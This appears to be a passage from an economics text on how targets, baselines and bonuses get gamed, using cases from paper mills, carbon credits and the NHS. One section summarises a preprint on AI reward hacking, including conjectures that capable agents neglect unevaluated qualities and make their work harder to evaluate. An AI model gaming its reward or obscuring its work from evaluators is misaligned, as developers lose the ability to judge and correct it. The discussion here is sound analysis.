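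Output fell by 359 trees per planter per day during the trial, or 19 per cent, after adjustment for weather and differences between planters. The fall was 266 trees on a short block, where 15 planters expected about five days' work, and 571 on a long block, where eight planters expected ten days. Bellemare and Shearer report these as falls of 15 and 40 per cent, but the second percentage uses an unusual point of comparison. Measured against the 1,821 trees a day that planters averaged on the long control block, the fall is 31 per cent.

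The long block gives the stronger evidence. Unadjusted average output there fell from 1,821 to 1,246 trees a day, while on the short block it fell by only 6 per cent, which could have been chance. The larger response on the long block fits the theory, because the planters there had longer to enjoy a higher rate. But the crew was also about half the size, which would have made it easier to agree to slow down. The manager later raised the rate to 20 cents, and output on the long block recovered only to 1,650. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may have feared that a full recovery would show they had held back.

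*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) found that warehouse workers barely reduced their effort when working faster would raise their later targets. The workers earned a bonus that depended on their speed relative to a target rate. The company randomly assigned 1,294 new recruits either to a scheme in which working faster raised their later targets or to one without this link. The link reduced effort by 0.1 per cent, which was not statistically significant, whereas a model of fully rational workers predicted a reduction of at least 5.5 per cent. In a second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, the reduction was 1.0 per cent.

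The workers did care about money, since a bonus with fixed targets had raised their effort by 12.5 per cent. But most of them seem to have missed that their speed today affected tomorrow's target. In an online version of the task, 19 per cent of the warehouse workers mentioned this when asked for the best strategy under the complex scheme, compared with 44 per cent under a simpler one. The tree planters' manager, by contrast, had told them outright that low output would bring a higher rate. The two studies are therefore compatible, because the ratchet effect can be large when agents understand how their results affect the next target. An enterprise director who negotiates a target every year is more likely to understand this than a new recruit in a warehouse.

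### Raising one's own baseline

Suppose an electricity customer normally uses 100 units a day and has joined a programme that pays it to use less. The grid operator averages the customer's use over ten ordinary days to set its baseline. On four later days, when power is scarce, the customer promises to cut its use by 10 units and is paid 5 for each unit it uses below the baseline.

An honest customer uses 90 units on each of those four days and earns 200. A dishonest one uses 110 units on each of the ten baseline days, which costs it an extra 100 at a price of 1 per unit. Its baseline is now 110, so it can use its normal 100 units on each of the four scarce days and still collect 200. It makes a profit of 100, and the operator pays for 40 units of savings that never took place.

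The customer profits from inflating its baseline whenever the number of paid days times the reward per unit exceeds the number of baseline days times the price of electricity. Here, 4 × 5 = 20 exceeds 10 × 1 = 10. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the inflation, and inflating by 20 units doubles the profit from inflating by 10. A customer that intends to make a real cut has just as strong an incentive to inflate. If it does so and then uses 90 units on the scarce days, it receives 400 instead of 200.

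A participant can also gain from a baseline without manipulating anything. If the customer was going to close for maintenance on a scarce day anyway, the operator pays it for a cut that the programme did not cause. The cut lacks what is usually called additionality, because it would have happened without the payment.

Voluntary programmes tend to attract customers who would have used less than their baseline anyway. Suppose ten customers all have a baseline of 100, but five already expect to use 90 on the scarce day and five expect to use 110. The first five can promise a cut of 10 and collect 50 each without changing their plans. The other five would have to cut 10 units before earning anything, so some may stay out. The baseline matches the average expected use of all ten customers, but it is too high for those most likely to join.

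### Two paper mills in Maine

In 2007, ISO New England, which runs the region's power grid, paid large customers to reduce their demand. A customer offered a cut for the following day and named a minimum price. If the operator accepted, it paid the day's market price for the reduction, measured against the customer's baseline. The initial baseline was the customer's average use for each hour over five working days. The operator then updated it daily, excluding days when it had accepted an offer.

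*Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), issued by the federal energy regulator FERC against Lincoln Paper and Tissue, describes how the mill, which had about 400 employees, used these rules. Lincoln normally generated some of its own electricity. During programme hours on its five baseline days, it turned its generator down by about 3 megawatts and bought the difference from the grid. This raised its purchases from about 16 megawatts to 19 and cost it roughly $10,000. It then ran the generator as usual and offered a reduction almost every working day for six months.

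Lincoln nearly always asked for the lowest price the rules allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour. This made acceptance almost certain, and each accepted offer kept that day's true consumption out of the baseline. FERC found that Lincoln had checked this feature of the rules with the company that enrolled it. The operator paid $445,901 for reductions that, according to FERC, never occurred. Lincoln's share was $379,016, about 38 times what it had spent raising the baseline. FERC ordered it to repay that sum with interest and imposed a $5 million penalty.

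A larger mill at Rumford did the same on the advice of a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services. According to a second *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the consultancy's managing member told the mill that it could recover the expected cost of about $120,000 within a week. The first day brought in $36,193. By February 2008 the operator had paid out $3.34 million, and FERC later fined the consultancy $7.5 million. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013), the mill settled separately, agreeing to pay a $10 million penalty and return its $2.84 million in profits, but FERC accepted about $3.04 million in all because the mill was bankrupt.

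Lincoln admitted turning down the generator but denied fraud. It argued that the rules did not define normal operation and that its generator was already reducing demand on the grid before the programme began. It said the baseline should be the mill's consumption with the generator turned down, and the programme should reward the existing reduction. FERC replied that demand response means using less than expected in response to a price or payment, and that Lincoln's reduction was not additional because it would have run its generator anyway. FERC also held that it did not have to forbid each trick in advance, since the procedure required customers to operate as they routinely would.

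These are the regulator's findings, and the penalties then went to federal court. *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Silkman*, a 2016 opinion by Woodlock, considered attempts by Lincoln, the consultancy and its managing member to have the cases dismissed. The dispute over whether the conduct was fraud does not affect the economic point, because Lincoln acknowledged how it had set its baseline.

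### Credits for a waste gas

Carbon credits created a similar opportunity for chemical plants. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which the Kyoto Protocol counted as 11,700 times as damaging to the climate as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country that burned the gas could earn credits for the emissions it avoided and sell them to buyers in richer countries. The baseline was the amount of gas the factory would otherwise have released, so a factory that generated more waste gas could destroy more of it and sell more credits.

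Suppose a factory makes 100 tonnes of refrigerant and 2 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste. Burning the HFC-23 earns it 23,400 credits. If it runs the process less carefully and generates 3 tonnes, it earns 35,100. At 10 euros a credit, the extra tonne brings in 117,000 euros. In *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007), Michael Wara estimated that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. He put the value of the credits at up to 4.7 billion euros and the cost of paying for the destruction directly at less than 100 million.

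The factories did burn the gas, so a check on the incinerator would have found nothing wrong. But burning the gas helps the climate only if the factory would otherwise have released it. When a factory produces a tonne only for the credits, the buyer of those credits may still emit another 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The mechanism's rules limited the problem by admitting only factories with an operating record from before 2005 and capping the refrigerant output and the rate of waste that could earn credits. A factory below its cap still had a reason to move up to it. Stronger evidence comes from Russia, where a related scheme, Joint Implementation, also issued credits for destroying waste gases. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that all the projects it examined increased their waste gas to unprecedented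 levels once they could earn credits by producing more. The study covered only a few plants, but the timing is hard to explain without the credits. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

### What the remedies cost

The ratchet effect and baseline inflation call for partly opposite remedies. Suppose the electricity customer really cuts its use from 100 units to 90 every day. If the operator keeps updating the baseline with the latest figures, the baseline will fall to 90 and the payments will stop, although the customer is still saving 10 units. The customer therefore has a reason not to cut too often. New England's rule left days with accepted offers out of the baseline calculation, which avoided this ratchet but also allowed Lincoln to keep most of its inflated baseline for months.

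The operator responded by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 in February 2008. It would then accept offers less often, and baselines would follow actual use more closely. However, the program would lose any genuine reduction that a customer would have supplied for less than $121.

An operator can fix the baseline using records that predate the programme, when customers had no reason to inflate their use, but this baseline goes out of date. If a customer's business shrinks and its normal use falls from 100 units to 80, it is paid 100 on every scarce day without cutting its use. If its normal use grows to 120, it has to save 20 units before it earns anything. New customers have no records, and customers who hear about the programme early may start inflating their use before the recording period ends.

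**Control groups.** The operator can instead compare participants with similar customers outside the programme on the same day. Suppose it randomly admits half of 1,000 willing customers. If those admitted use 92 units on average and the rest use 97, the programme has saved about 5 units per participant. No single participant can change this comparison much, and a hot afternoon or public holiday affects both groups. However, the operator must turn away 500 willing customers, and the comparison gives only an average saving. A customer that used 85 units may have made a large cut or may normally use little, so the method is better for judging the programme than for paying each member. A paper mill with its own power station is also unlikely to have a close match among other customers.

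Head office could use the same idea by setting each depot's quota from the other depots' results, so that a good month would not raise a depot's own quota. This works only if the depots do similar work and do not collude. The tree planters' rate depended on the crew's average, so each planter had little influence over it, but output still fell. On the short block, nearly all of the fall came on the second day, after the planters had time to talk.

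Moving people between jobs also weakens the link between present output and future terms. A depot manager who will move on next month gains little by holding back output to keep next month's quota low, but the depot loses her knowledge of the workshop when she leaves. Bellemare and Shearer see the smaller effect they found on the short block as support for moving people, though the comparison is uncertain because the crews differed in size.

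If head office could bind itself to the original terms for both months, the able depot would return 100 machines each time. The company would get 50 more machines, and pay 50 more in bonuses, than if the depot hid its ability and head office left the terms alone. But head office would learn in the first month that the quota is too low for this depot and be unable to act on it. Freixas and colleagues show that a planner who can commit never does worse than one who cannot, because the planner could always commit to what they would have done anyway.

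They suggest several reasons why planners still seldom commit to long-term terms. A planner may be free to change the terms later, or a successor may not feel bound by them. Long-term plans are expensive to design for many firms at once. The planner may also learn something new about costs or demand, so a good commitment would have to specify in advance how the terms should change in response. A commitment with an end date only postpones the problem, since in the final year of a five-year plan the enterprise again has reason to hold back before the next target is set.

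A long commitment also makes an inflated baseline more valuable to the participant. The electricity customer spends 100 to raise its baseline by 10 units, and earns 200 from the increase if the baseline lasts for four scarce days or 2,000 if it lasts for forty. A principal that intends to keep a baseline for years therefore has more reason to check how the participant behaved while the baseline was being set.

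## Meeting the terms and missing the purpose

A depot can serve head office badly without inflating a baseline, holding back output or lying. If it meets its promise to repair 40 machines by fixing those with loose belts and leaving those with seized gearboxes in the yard, head office has no grounds for complaint, because the depot promised only a number of repairs.

Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract because it leaves out something that matters to the parties. They may not have foreseen it, or may be unable to prove to a court whether it happened. Head office could add a clause about gearboxes, but the depot might then save time on safety tests. At some point, further clauses would cost more to write and check than they were worth.

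### Tasks that compete for attention

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employers could measure some of their output. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right, because incentive pay affects which duties people attend to as well as how hard they work.

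Suppose a test measures basic skills precisely and nothing measures higher-order thinking. An extra unit of effort is worth *B*₁ if the teacher spends it on basic skills and *B*₂ if she spends it on thinking. For every unit she adds to basic skills, she withdraws *k* units from thinking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is then

*b* = *B*₁ − *kB*₂.

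If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and do not interfere, the best bonus is 1. If each unit added to basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking, the best bonus is 0.5. If teaching basic skills makes thinking easier to teach, *k* is negative and the best bonus is above 1. In every case, the best bonus is closer to zero when the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk.

Suppose that thinking is worth 3 and *k* is still 0.5. The formula gives −0.5, so the school would gain by penalising high scores. But a teacher could easily lower her students' scores on purpose, so the best practical bonus is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate and basic skills are valuable. This result depends on teachers doing some of the unmeasured work without a bonus.

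Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful. For a fixed wage, the builder will work a certain number of hours and does not mind how he divides them between speed and care. If the homeowner offers any bonus for speed, the builder puts every hour into speed. Since a careless job is worth nothing to the homeowner in this model, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk.

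The result is so extreme because, to the builder, an hour of care and an hour of speed are perfect substitutes. Real contracts are roughly consistent with the idea. Commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion, while home renovation contracts seldom do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to commercial buyers being able to specify and check quality more easily. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change their plans during the work, which would void any deadline.

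The same reasoning may explain why owners face stronger incentives than employees. At the time of the paper, fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. A large sales bonus could lead an employed manager to neglect upkeep, because he does not bear the resulting loss in the restaurant's value. A franchisee does bear it, because she owns the business.

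In the incomplete contract theory developed by Grossman, Hart and Moore, ownership matters instead because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation requires only that changes in the restaurant's value be hard to measure.

### When the measure points the wrong way

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterises performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. A small, similar model shows why an accurate measure can still be a poor basis for pay.

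Let *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂) be the depot's effort on loose belts and on seized gearboxes. The value to the company is *f*·*a*, which means *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and the measured count is *g*·*a*. Effort costs the depot |*a*|²/2, or half the sum of the squares. Head office pays *b* for each unit counted, and a fixed sum that does not affect effort. The derivation has three steps:

1. The depot chooses *a* to maximise *b*(*g*·*a*) − |*a*|²/2, so its best effort is *a* = *bg*.
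2. The surplus, which is value minus the cost of effort, is therefore *b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²|*g*|²/2. Pay drops out because it only moves money between the two parties.
3. The surplus is largest when *b** = (*f*·*g*)/|*g*|².

Suppose the company values both kinds of effort equally, so *f* = (1, 1). A unit of effort on belts adds 3 to the count, while a unit on gearboxes adds 1, so *g* = (3, 1). Then *f*·*g* is 4, |*g*|² is 10 and the best rate is 0.4.

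| Pay per unit counted | Effort on belts | Effort on gearboxes | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

If head office could direct the depot's effort itself, it would choose one unit of each kind and get a surplus of 1. With the best rate, the surplus is 0.8. At a rate of 1, the depot works so hard on belts that the company would be better off with no incentive.

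The share of the ideal surplus that head office can obtain is (*f*·*g*)²/(|*f*|²|*g*|²), the squared cosine of the angle between *f* and *g*, so it depends on how well the measure is aligned with the value. The scale of the measure doesn't matter, because doubling every count halves the best rate. If *g* were (1, −1), so that effort on gearboxes lowered the count, *f*·*g* would be zero and head office would do best to offer no incentive.

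The count in this example contains no random error, so better record-keeping would not help. Head office might do better with a less precise measure, such as an inspector's score that responds equally to both kinds of effort but also varies by chance. Holmstrom and Milgrom put the cost of the resulting risk at *rb*²σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the error and *r* is the depot's aversion to risk. If *r*σ² is 0.2, the maximum surplus is about 0.91 under the inspector's score, compared with 0.8 under the exact count. The score remains the better basis for pay until *r*σ² reaches 0.5.

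A measure that correlates strongly with value in past records may still be misaligned. In a month with many breakdowns, the depot may return more machines and create more value however it divides its effort, so the count and the value rise together. An extra unit of effort on belts still adds three times as much to the count as to the value.

The best rate is lower if the depot already cares about the company. Suppose each unit of value to the company is worth 0.5 to the depot. The surplus is then 0.75 with no bonus and rises to 0.95 at the best rate, which is 0.2. A rate of 0.4, which is best for an indifferent depot, gives a surplus of 0.75, no better than offering no bonus.

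When a depot announces a target, the penalty for missing it discourages exaggerated promises but also increases the distortion when the depot is in danger of falling short. Under the Soviet bonus formula, a depot that knows what it will deliver plans as if each unit counted were worth β, so head office would set β at 0.4 for an indifferent depot. If it keeps the proportions of the earlier example, α is 0.2 and γ is 1.2. The depot plans for a count of 4 and promises it. Then a shortage of parts takes 3 off the count. Each missing unit would cost the depot 1.2, so it works harder until the count is back to 4, with most of the extra effort going into belts. The surplus from its effort falls from 0.8 to 0.35. A penalty this steep makes sense only if a missing machine does enough damage elsewhere.

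### Targets in the English health service

From 2001, England's Department of Health gave each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which mattered most. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror", because managers with poor results risked being publicly shamed and losing their jobs. The government chose the targets, so the case is about how organisations keep published obligations, not how they choose them.

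Reported performance improved quickly:

- In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were using them.
- Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40 per cent. After it became a key target for the star ratings, the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.
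- By March 2003, hardly anyone in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital admission, according to the official figures. The share was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish star ratings or tie sanctions to a few key targets, and their reported waits generally did not improve. A trend common to all four health services is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement in England.

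Bevan and Hood also collected cases in which organisations met a target at the expense of patients. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, and in many areas they stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies. Others cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. There were strong allegations that ambulance services moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes.

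In the most serious case, a major hospital's eye clinic had a waiting-time target for new patients but none for follow-up appointments, and it met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. According to the hospital's incident records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The clinic may have recorded every new appointment accurately, but it still moved care away from patients whose treatment could not wait.

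The ratings were also a poor guide to the quality of care, and a hospital with the top rating could have a dangerously poor department. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

How common these practices were is harder to say. Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organisations, between 7 and 33 per cent in the studies they cite, gamed the targets. But those figures come from checks for altered records, so they do not show how many organisations diverted real care. In 2004/05, according to official figures, 96 per cent of A&E patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. False records could explain part of the gap, but so could faulty memories or disagreement about when a visit began.

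### Were patients better off?

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knew how much of the improvements was genuine, or how much unmeasured losses offset them, because the government had not systematically audited the figures. A hospital that reports meeting a target may provide excellent care overall, may have neglected other patients, may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or may have altered the data.

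Later research on the four-hour target found a large benefit. From 2004, the target required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours, a share later reduced to 95 per cent, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the unusual number of patients who left shortly before the limit to estimate what would have happened without it. They found that the target shortened visits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced mortality by 14 per cent.

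The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, since a patient moved to a ward no longer counts as waiting in A&E. These extra admissions might themselves have saved lives. In an earlier version of the paper, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) examined this by comparing patients with different conditions and hospitals with different levels of crowding. Mortality fell most where waits fell most, but not where admissions rose most. In a summary for VoxEU, they acknowledge that this comparison does not establish causation.

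The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates that the gain cost roughly £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in good health, about what the NHS routinely accepts when deciding which treatments to fund. On these estimates, the target was reasonable but not exceptional value for money.

Defenders of targets draw stronger conclusions from the evidence. Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, had "no doubt" that the combination of targets and terror worked in England, because it focused managers on reducing waits. In a debate covered by Medical Xpress (2017), supporters of the four-hour target argued that scrapping it would make hospitals' problems worse, even though the NHS as a whole had not met it since 2015. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) cites Canadian and English data that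 link long waits to more deaths. Such data are a good reason to shorten waits, but they do not show which rewards or penalties would do so with the fewest side effects.

These findings are compatible with Bevan and Hood's cases, because a target can distort decisions and still leave people better off, just as the depot's count produced a surplus at a rate of 0.4. The evidence on mortality concerns A&E, whereas the patients who lost their sight were waiting for follow-up appointments at an eye clinic, so neither result can be used to judge the targets in the other service. The case for the four-hour A&E target is the strongest. For planned admissions and ambulances, the evidence shows faster reported service but not how much patients gained overall.

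### Adding terms

Head office could count the two kinds of repair separately. In the example, it would pay one-third for each loose-belt repair and 1 for each seized-gearbox repair. The depot would then put one unit of effort into each task and produce the full surplus of 1. This works because the counts cover everything the company values. If safety testing is just as valuable and nobody measures it, the ideal surplus rises to 1.5 but the depot still produces 1.

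Manheim makes a similar point about schools. If a school's score is based only on reading and arithmetic, the school is under pressure to drop science, art and physical education. Even a crude measure of an omitted subject can help by reducing that pressure. But each new measure creates new opportunities for gaming, and several measures offer little protection if the agent can exploit them all in the same way, such as by cheating in every exam. A long list of measures may also leave people unsure what to aim for.

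The star ratings show the limits of this approach, since they used about 50 kinds of target and still missed most of what determines clinical quality. Bevan and Hood compare good measures to dials, which can be read directly, and poor ones to tin openers, which show only that something needs investigation. The crude death rate is a tin opener, because a hospital that treats sicker patients may have a high rate without giving bad care. Heavy penalties for a high rate may discourage surgeons from accepting the patients who most need an operation.

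According to The King's Fund, a health policy charity, a later review of NHS standards proposed more specific terms for emergency care, measuring how long patients waited for a first clinical assessment and how long the most critically ill waited for a package of treatment. A single four-hour limit gives a stroke and a sprained ankle the same weight. The proposed measures would have distinguished them, but would also have given hospitals an incentive to influence which patients counted as critically ill.

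### Hiding or varying the measure

If the depot does not know which repairs will count, it cannot concentrate on them. Suppose it has ten spare hours, and at the end of the month head office will toss a coin to decide whether to pay 10 for each hour spent on belts or 10 for each hour spent on gearboxes. Ten hours on belts would earn either 100 or nothing, while five hours on each would earn 50 for certain. The average is the same, so a depot that dislikes risk will split its time, but one indifferent to risk has no reason to.

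Head office could give both kinds of depot a reason to split their hours evenly by paying for whichever task received fewer hours. Ten hours on belts would then earn nothing, and an even split would earn 50. But if head office reserves the right to choose the measure after seeing the results, the depot may suspect that head office will choose the cheaper one. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the rule open, such as the weights on measures that everyone knows, and giving the choice to someone with no stake in it.

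Secrecy creates another problem when pay depends on a promise, because the depot cannot promise an amount of something that head office refuses to name. Head office could publish the promised count and keep secret which repaired machines it will test for quality. Such secrecy tends not to last because, as Manheim notes, people can work out what the principal rewards by seeing who gets paid. A secret measure therefore works best if the principal uses it once and then changes it.

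Bevan and Hood recommend uncertainty about monitoring. They would make the procedure public and disclose the details afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers know the locations but not whether a given camera is switched on. For hospitals, it would mean inspectors arriving at random and checking things managers had not prepared for.

### Relying on judgement

An experienced engineer can look round the yard, notice the gearboxes and ask why they are still there. A principal who lets such judgements affect pay no longer has to specify every good and bad way of reaching a target. Bevan and Hood think a visit might have exposed the failures in children's heart surgery at a Bristol hospital, where many patients died in the 1990s and staff were distressed by what they saw. Even if the star ratings had existed then, they would not have reflected the deaths. Research on nursing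 homes in the United States and Australia found that visiting inspectors almost always got a useful tip from a member of staff.

People can also game evaluations that rely on judgement. Manheim gives the example of programmers who rate one another's work. The ratings may discourage hasty code that would be expensive to maintain, but they also reward programmers for flattering colleagues and looking busy. If the programmers share a fixed sum in bonuses, each one also gains by giving the others lower ratings. Frequent evaluations take time away from work, and people may find them unfair.

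A discretionary bonus also makes the agent less sure that the principal will pay. If the depot keeps its announced promise but the engineer withholds the bonus over something the promise did not mention, the manager has less reason to take future terms seriously. One compromise is to pay a modest amount for the promised count and judge the rest of the work separately.

### Asking for less

Head office can also weaken the incentive or abandon it. In the depot example, a weak incentive is better than none, because an indifferent depot does nothing unless it is paid. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a home builder works willingly for a fixed wage but abandons careful work as soon as there is a bonus for speed, so it is best to offer no incentive. Whether to drop a target therefore depends on how much good work the agent would do without it and how much of that work the target would displace.

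English hospitals had many dedicated staff before the star ratings, but long waits had persisted for 40 years. The experience of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland suggests that waits would have been longer without strong targets. More freedom may help in other settings. Manheim cites research on civil servants that found autonomy more effective than close measurement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest redesigning jobs. Head office could give one team the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give another team the rest for a fixed wage. The workers who repair machines with loose belts could then earn a bonus without being tempted to neglect gearboxes, because another team would handle those. In their model, this split is best even when the two workers are equally able. The tasks must be separable, which is easier in a workshop than in a classroom where the same lesson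 teaches spelling and argument.

Restrictions can also replace bonuses. An employer who cannot measure how well a salesperson looks after customers may forbid her from selling other companies' products during working hours. She then has fewer profitable activities to draw her away from the customers. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that employers will impose the most restrictions where the useful work is hardest to measure.

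Manheim also suggests keeping a measure but using it only for diagnosis. Head office could use the monthly count to find depots that need help, and ask the strongest depots to advise them. It is hard to keep a measure to that use. A reading check for English six-year-olds began as a way to identify children who needed support, but became a way to judge teachers and schools. Limits can also turn into targets. After regulators capped the working hours of airline crews, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

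### An application to AI agents

Developers often train AI systems with a reward model, a program that scores their output. Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Wang and Huang apply multitask theory to this problem in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a preprint with no experiments.

In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. The developer values all of them but evaluates only some. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluator's reward and 1 − λ to the developer's values. They prove that the agent puts no more effort into the unevaluated qualities than the developer would choose, and usually less, and that this leaves the developer worse off.

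For example, suppose accuracy and clarity are equally valuable, only clarity earns a reward, and λ is 0.5. If the evaluator's reward for clarity matches its value to the developer, the agent gives clarity a weight of 1 and accuracy 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into clarity instead of half, and the developer loses about 5 per cent of the achievable value. The theorem guarantees some loss, but the loss may be small.

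Wang and Huang also propose an index that divides the agent's weight on each quality by the developer's. Developers could estimate it before releasing a system if they also knew λ and their own values, because they can inspect a reward model in ways that employers cannot inspect most human incentives. Wang and Huang claim that an index above 1 means too much effort, but a quality with an index above 1 can still receive too little, because qualities compete for the same budget. For example, if three qualities are equally valuable, λ is 0.5 and the rewards are 5, 1.2 and zero, the second quality has an index of 1.1, yet in the square-root example it receives about 12 per cent of the effort instead of a third.

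Their next result concerns agents that use many tools. Each pair of tools can fail in a new way, such as one passing the other a file in the wrong format, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities that the developer evaluates falls towards zero. The result assumes, among other things, that evaluating each quality has a minimum cost.

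They also claim to prove that the distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed share of unevaluated qualities. The proof relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, which their earlier theorem does not establish and which need not be true. In the square-root example, the developer loses about 5 per cent when it evaluates one of two qualities. If there are 100 equally valuable qualities and the developer evaluates only one, with the same reward, the loss falls to about 0.5 per cent, because the agent treats the other 99 alike. The loss would be much larger if the reward for the evaluated quality grew with the number of qualities.

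Wang and Huang label their most alarming claims as conjectures. They suggest that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that beyond this point a more capable agent might serve the developer worse. Their argument assumes that evaluation gets no better, and may get worse, as agents become more capable. They have not proved that the agent's behaviour changes at a single threshold. They propose testing the claim about tools by giving the same model progressively larger sets of tools and checking whether the qualities that nobody rewards deteriorate.

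## Bonuses paid at a threshold

If pay jumps at a single number, a depot can have an incentive to act against the company's interests, even when the count covers everything the company values. Suppose the depot has promised 100 repairs this month. Head office could pay a lump sum of 20 if the count reaches 100 and nothing if it falls short, or 0.2 for every repair. A depot that returns exactly 100 machines earns 20 either way.

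At 99 repairs, one more, real or invented, earns the depot 20 under the lump-sum rule but only 0.2 under steady pay. The lump-sum rule also gives a depot no reason to keep working if it has returned only 70 machines by the last day and cannot reach 100. A depot that has passed 100 does better to save further work for next month, when the count starts again from zero.

Earlier in the month the depot does not know where it will finish. Suppose late parts and lucky diagnoses make the final count vary around the depot's plan, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. Planning one more repair is then worth 20 times the increase in the chance of reaching 100:

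| Planned repairs | Chance of the bonus | Value of planning one more, lump sum | Value of planning one more, steady pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Almost 0% | Almost 0 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 2% | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| 95 | 16% | 1.06 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50% | 1.59 | 0.2 |
| 110 | 98% | 0.18 | 0.2 |

Uncertainty spreads the incentive over a range of plans, but a depot far below that range still has almost no reason to try harder.

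### Moving work, gambling and giving up

A depot that can repair 90 machines a month earns no bonus if it returns 90 in April and 90 in May. If it holds back ten finished machines in April and releases them in May, it returns 80 and then 100, and earns a bonus of 20. The company pays this bonus even though it gets ten machines later. Under steady pay, the depot would earn 36 over the two months however it divided the work.

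Managers can also bring results forward. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a heavy-equipment manufacturer whose managers shipped unfinished products from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sales in time for their bonuses. Workers then finished the products in a warehouse near the customer, at considerable extra cost. Another manufacturer announced in September that prices would rise by 10 per cent on 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order before the bonus year ended. By November it was clear that the managers would miss their targets anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Jensen interprets this as an attempt to load costs onto a year when the targets were already out of reach, though a struggling company might have reported a record loss without that motive.

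A depot just short of the threshold also has reason to gamble. Suppose it has returned 95 machines with one day left. Careful work would add three repairs for certain. A rushed method would add five with a probability of 30 per cent and otherwise none, an average of 1.5. Under steady pay, the depot would earn 0.6 from careful work and an average of 0.3 from the rushed method. Under the lump-sum rule, it would earn nothing from careful work and an average of 6 from the rushed method. A depot at 98 machines would prefer careful work, because three more repairs would secure the bonus. It would refuse even a method that added 20 repairs half the time and none the other half.

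A bonus may also reward attempts that were not worth making if luck alone can push a result past the threshold. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies engineers who propose new features for an online product. The company launches a feature only if a trial on real users shows an improvement above a threshold. At a common setting, a feature with no effect passes 2.5 per cent of the time. If the engineer values the effort of running a trial at 1, any launch bonus above 40 makes it profitable to test features that the engineer knows have no effect.

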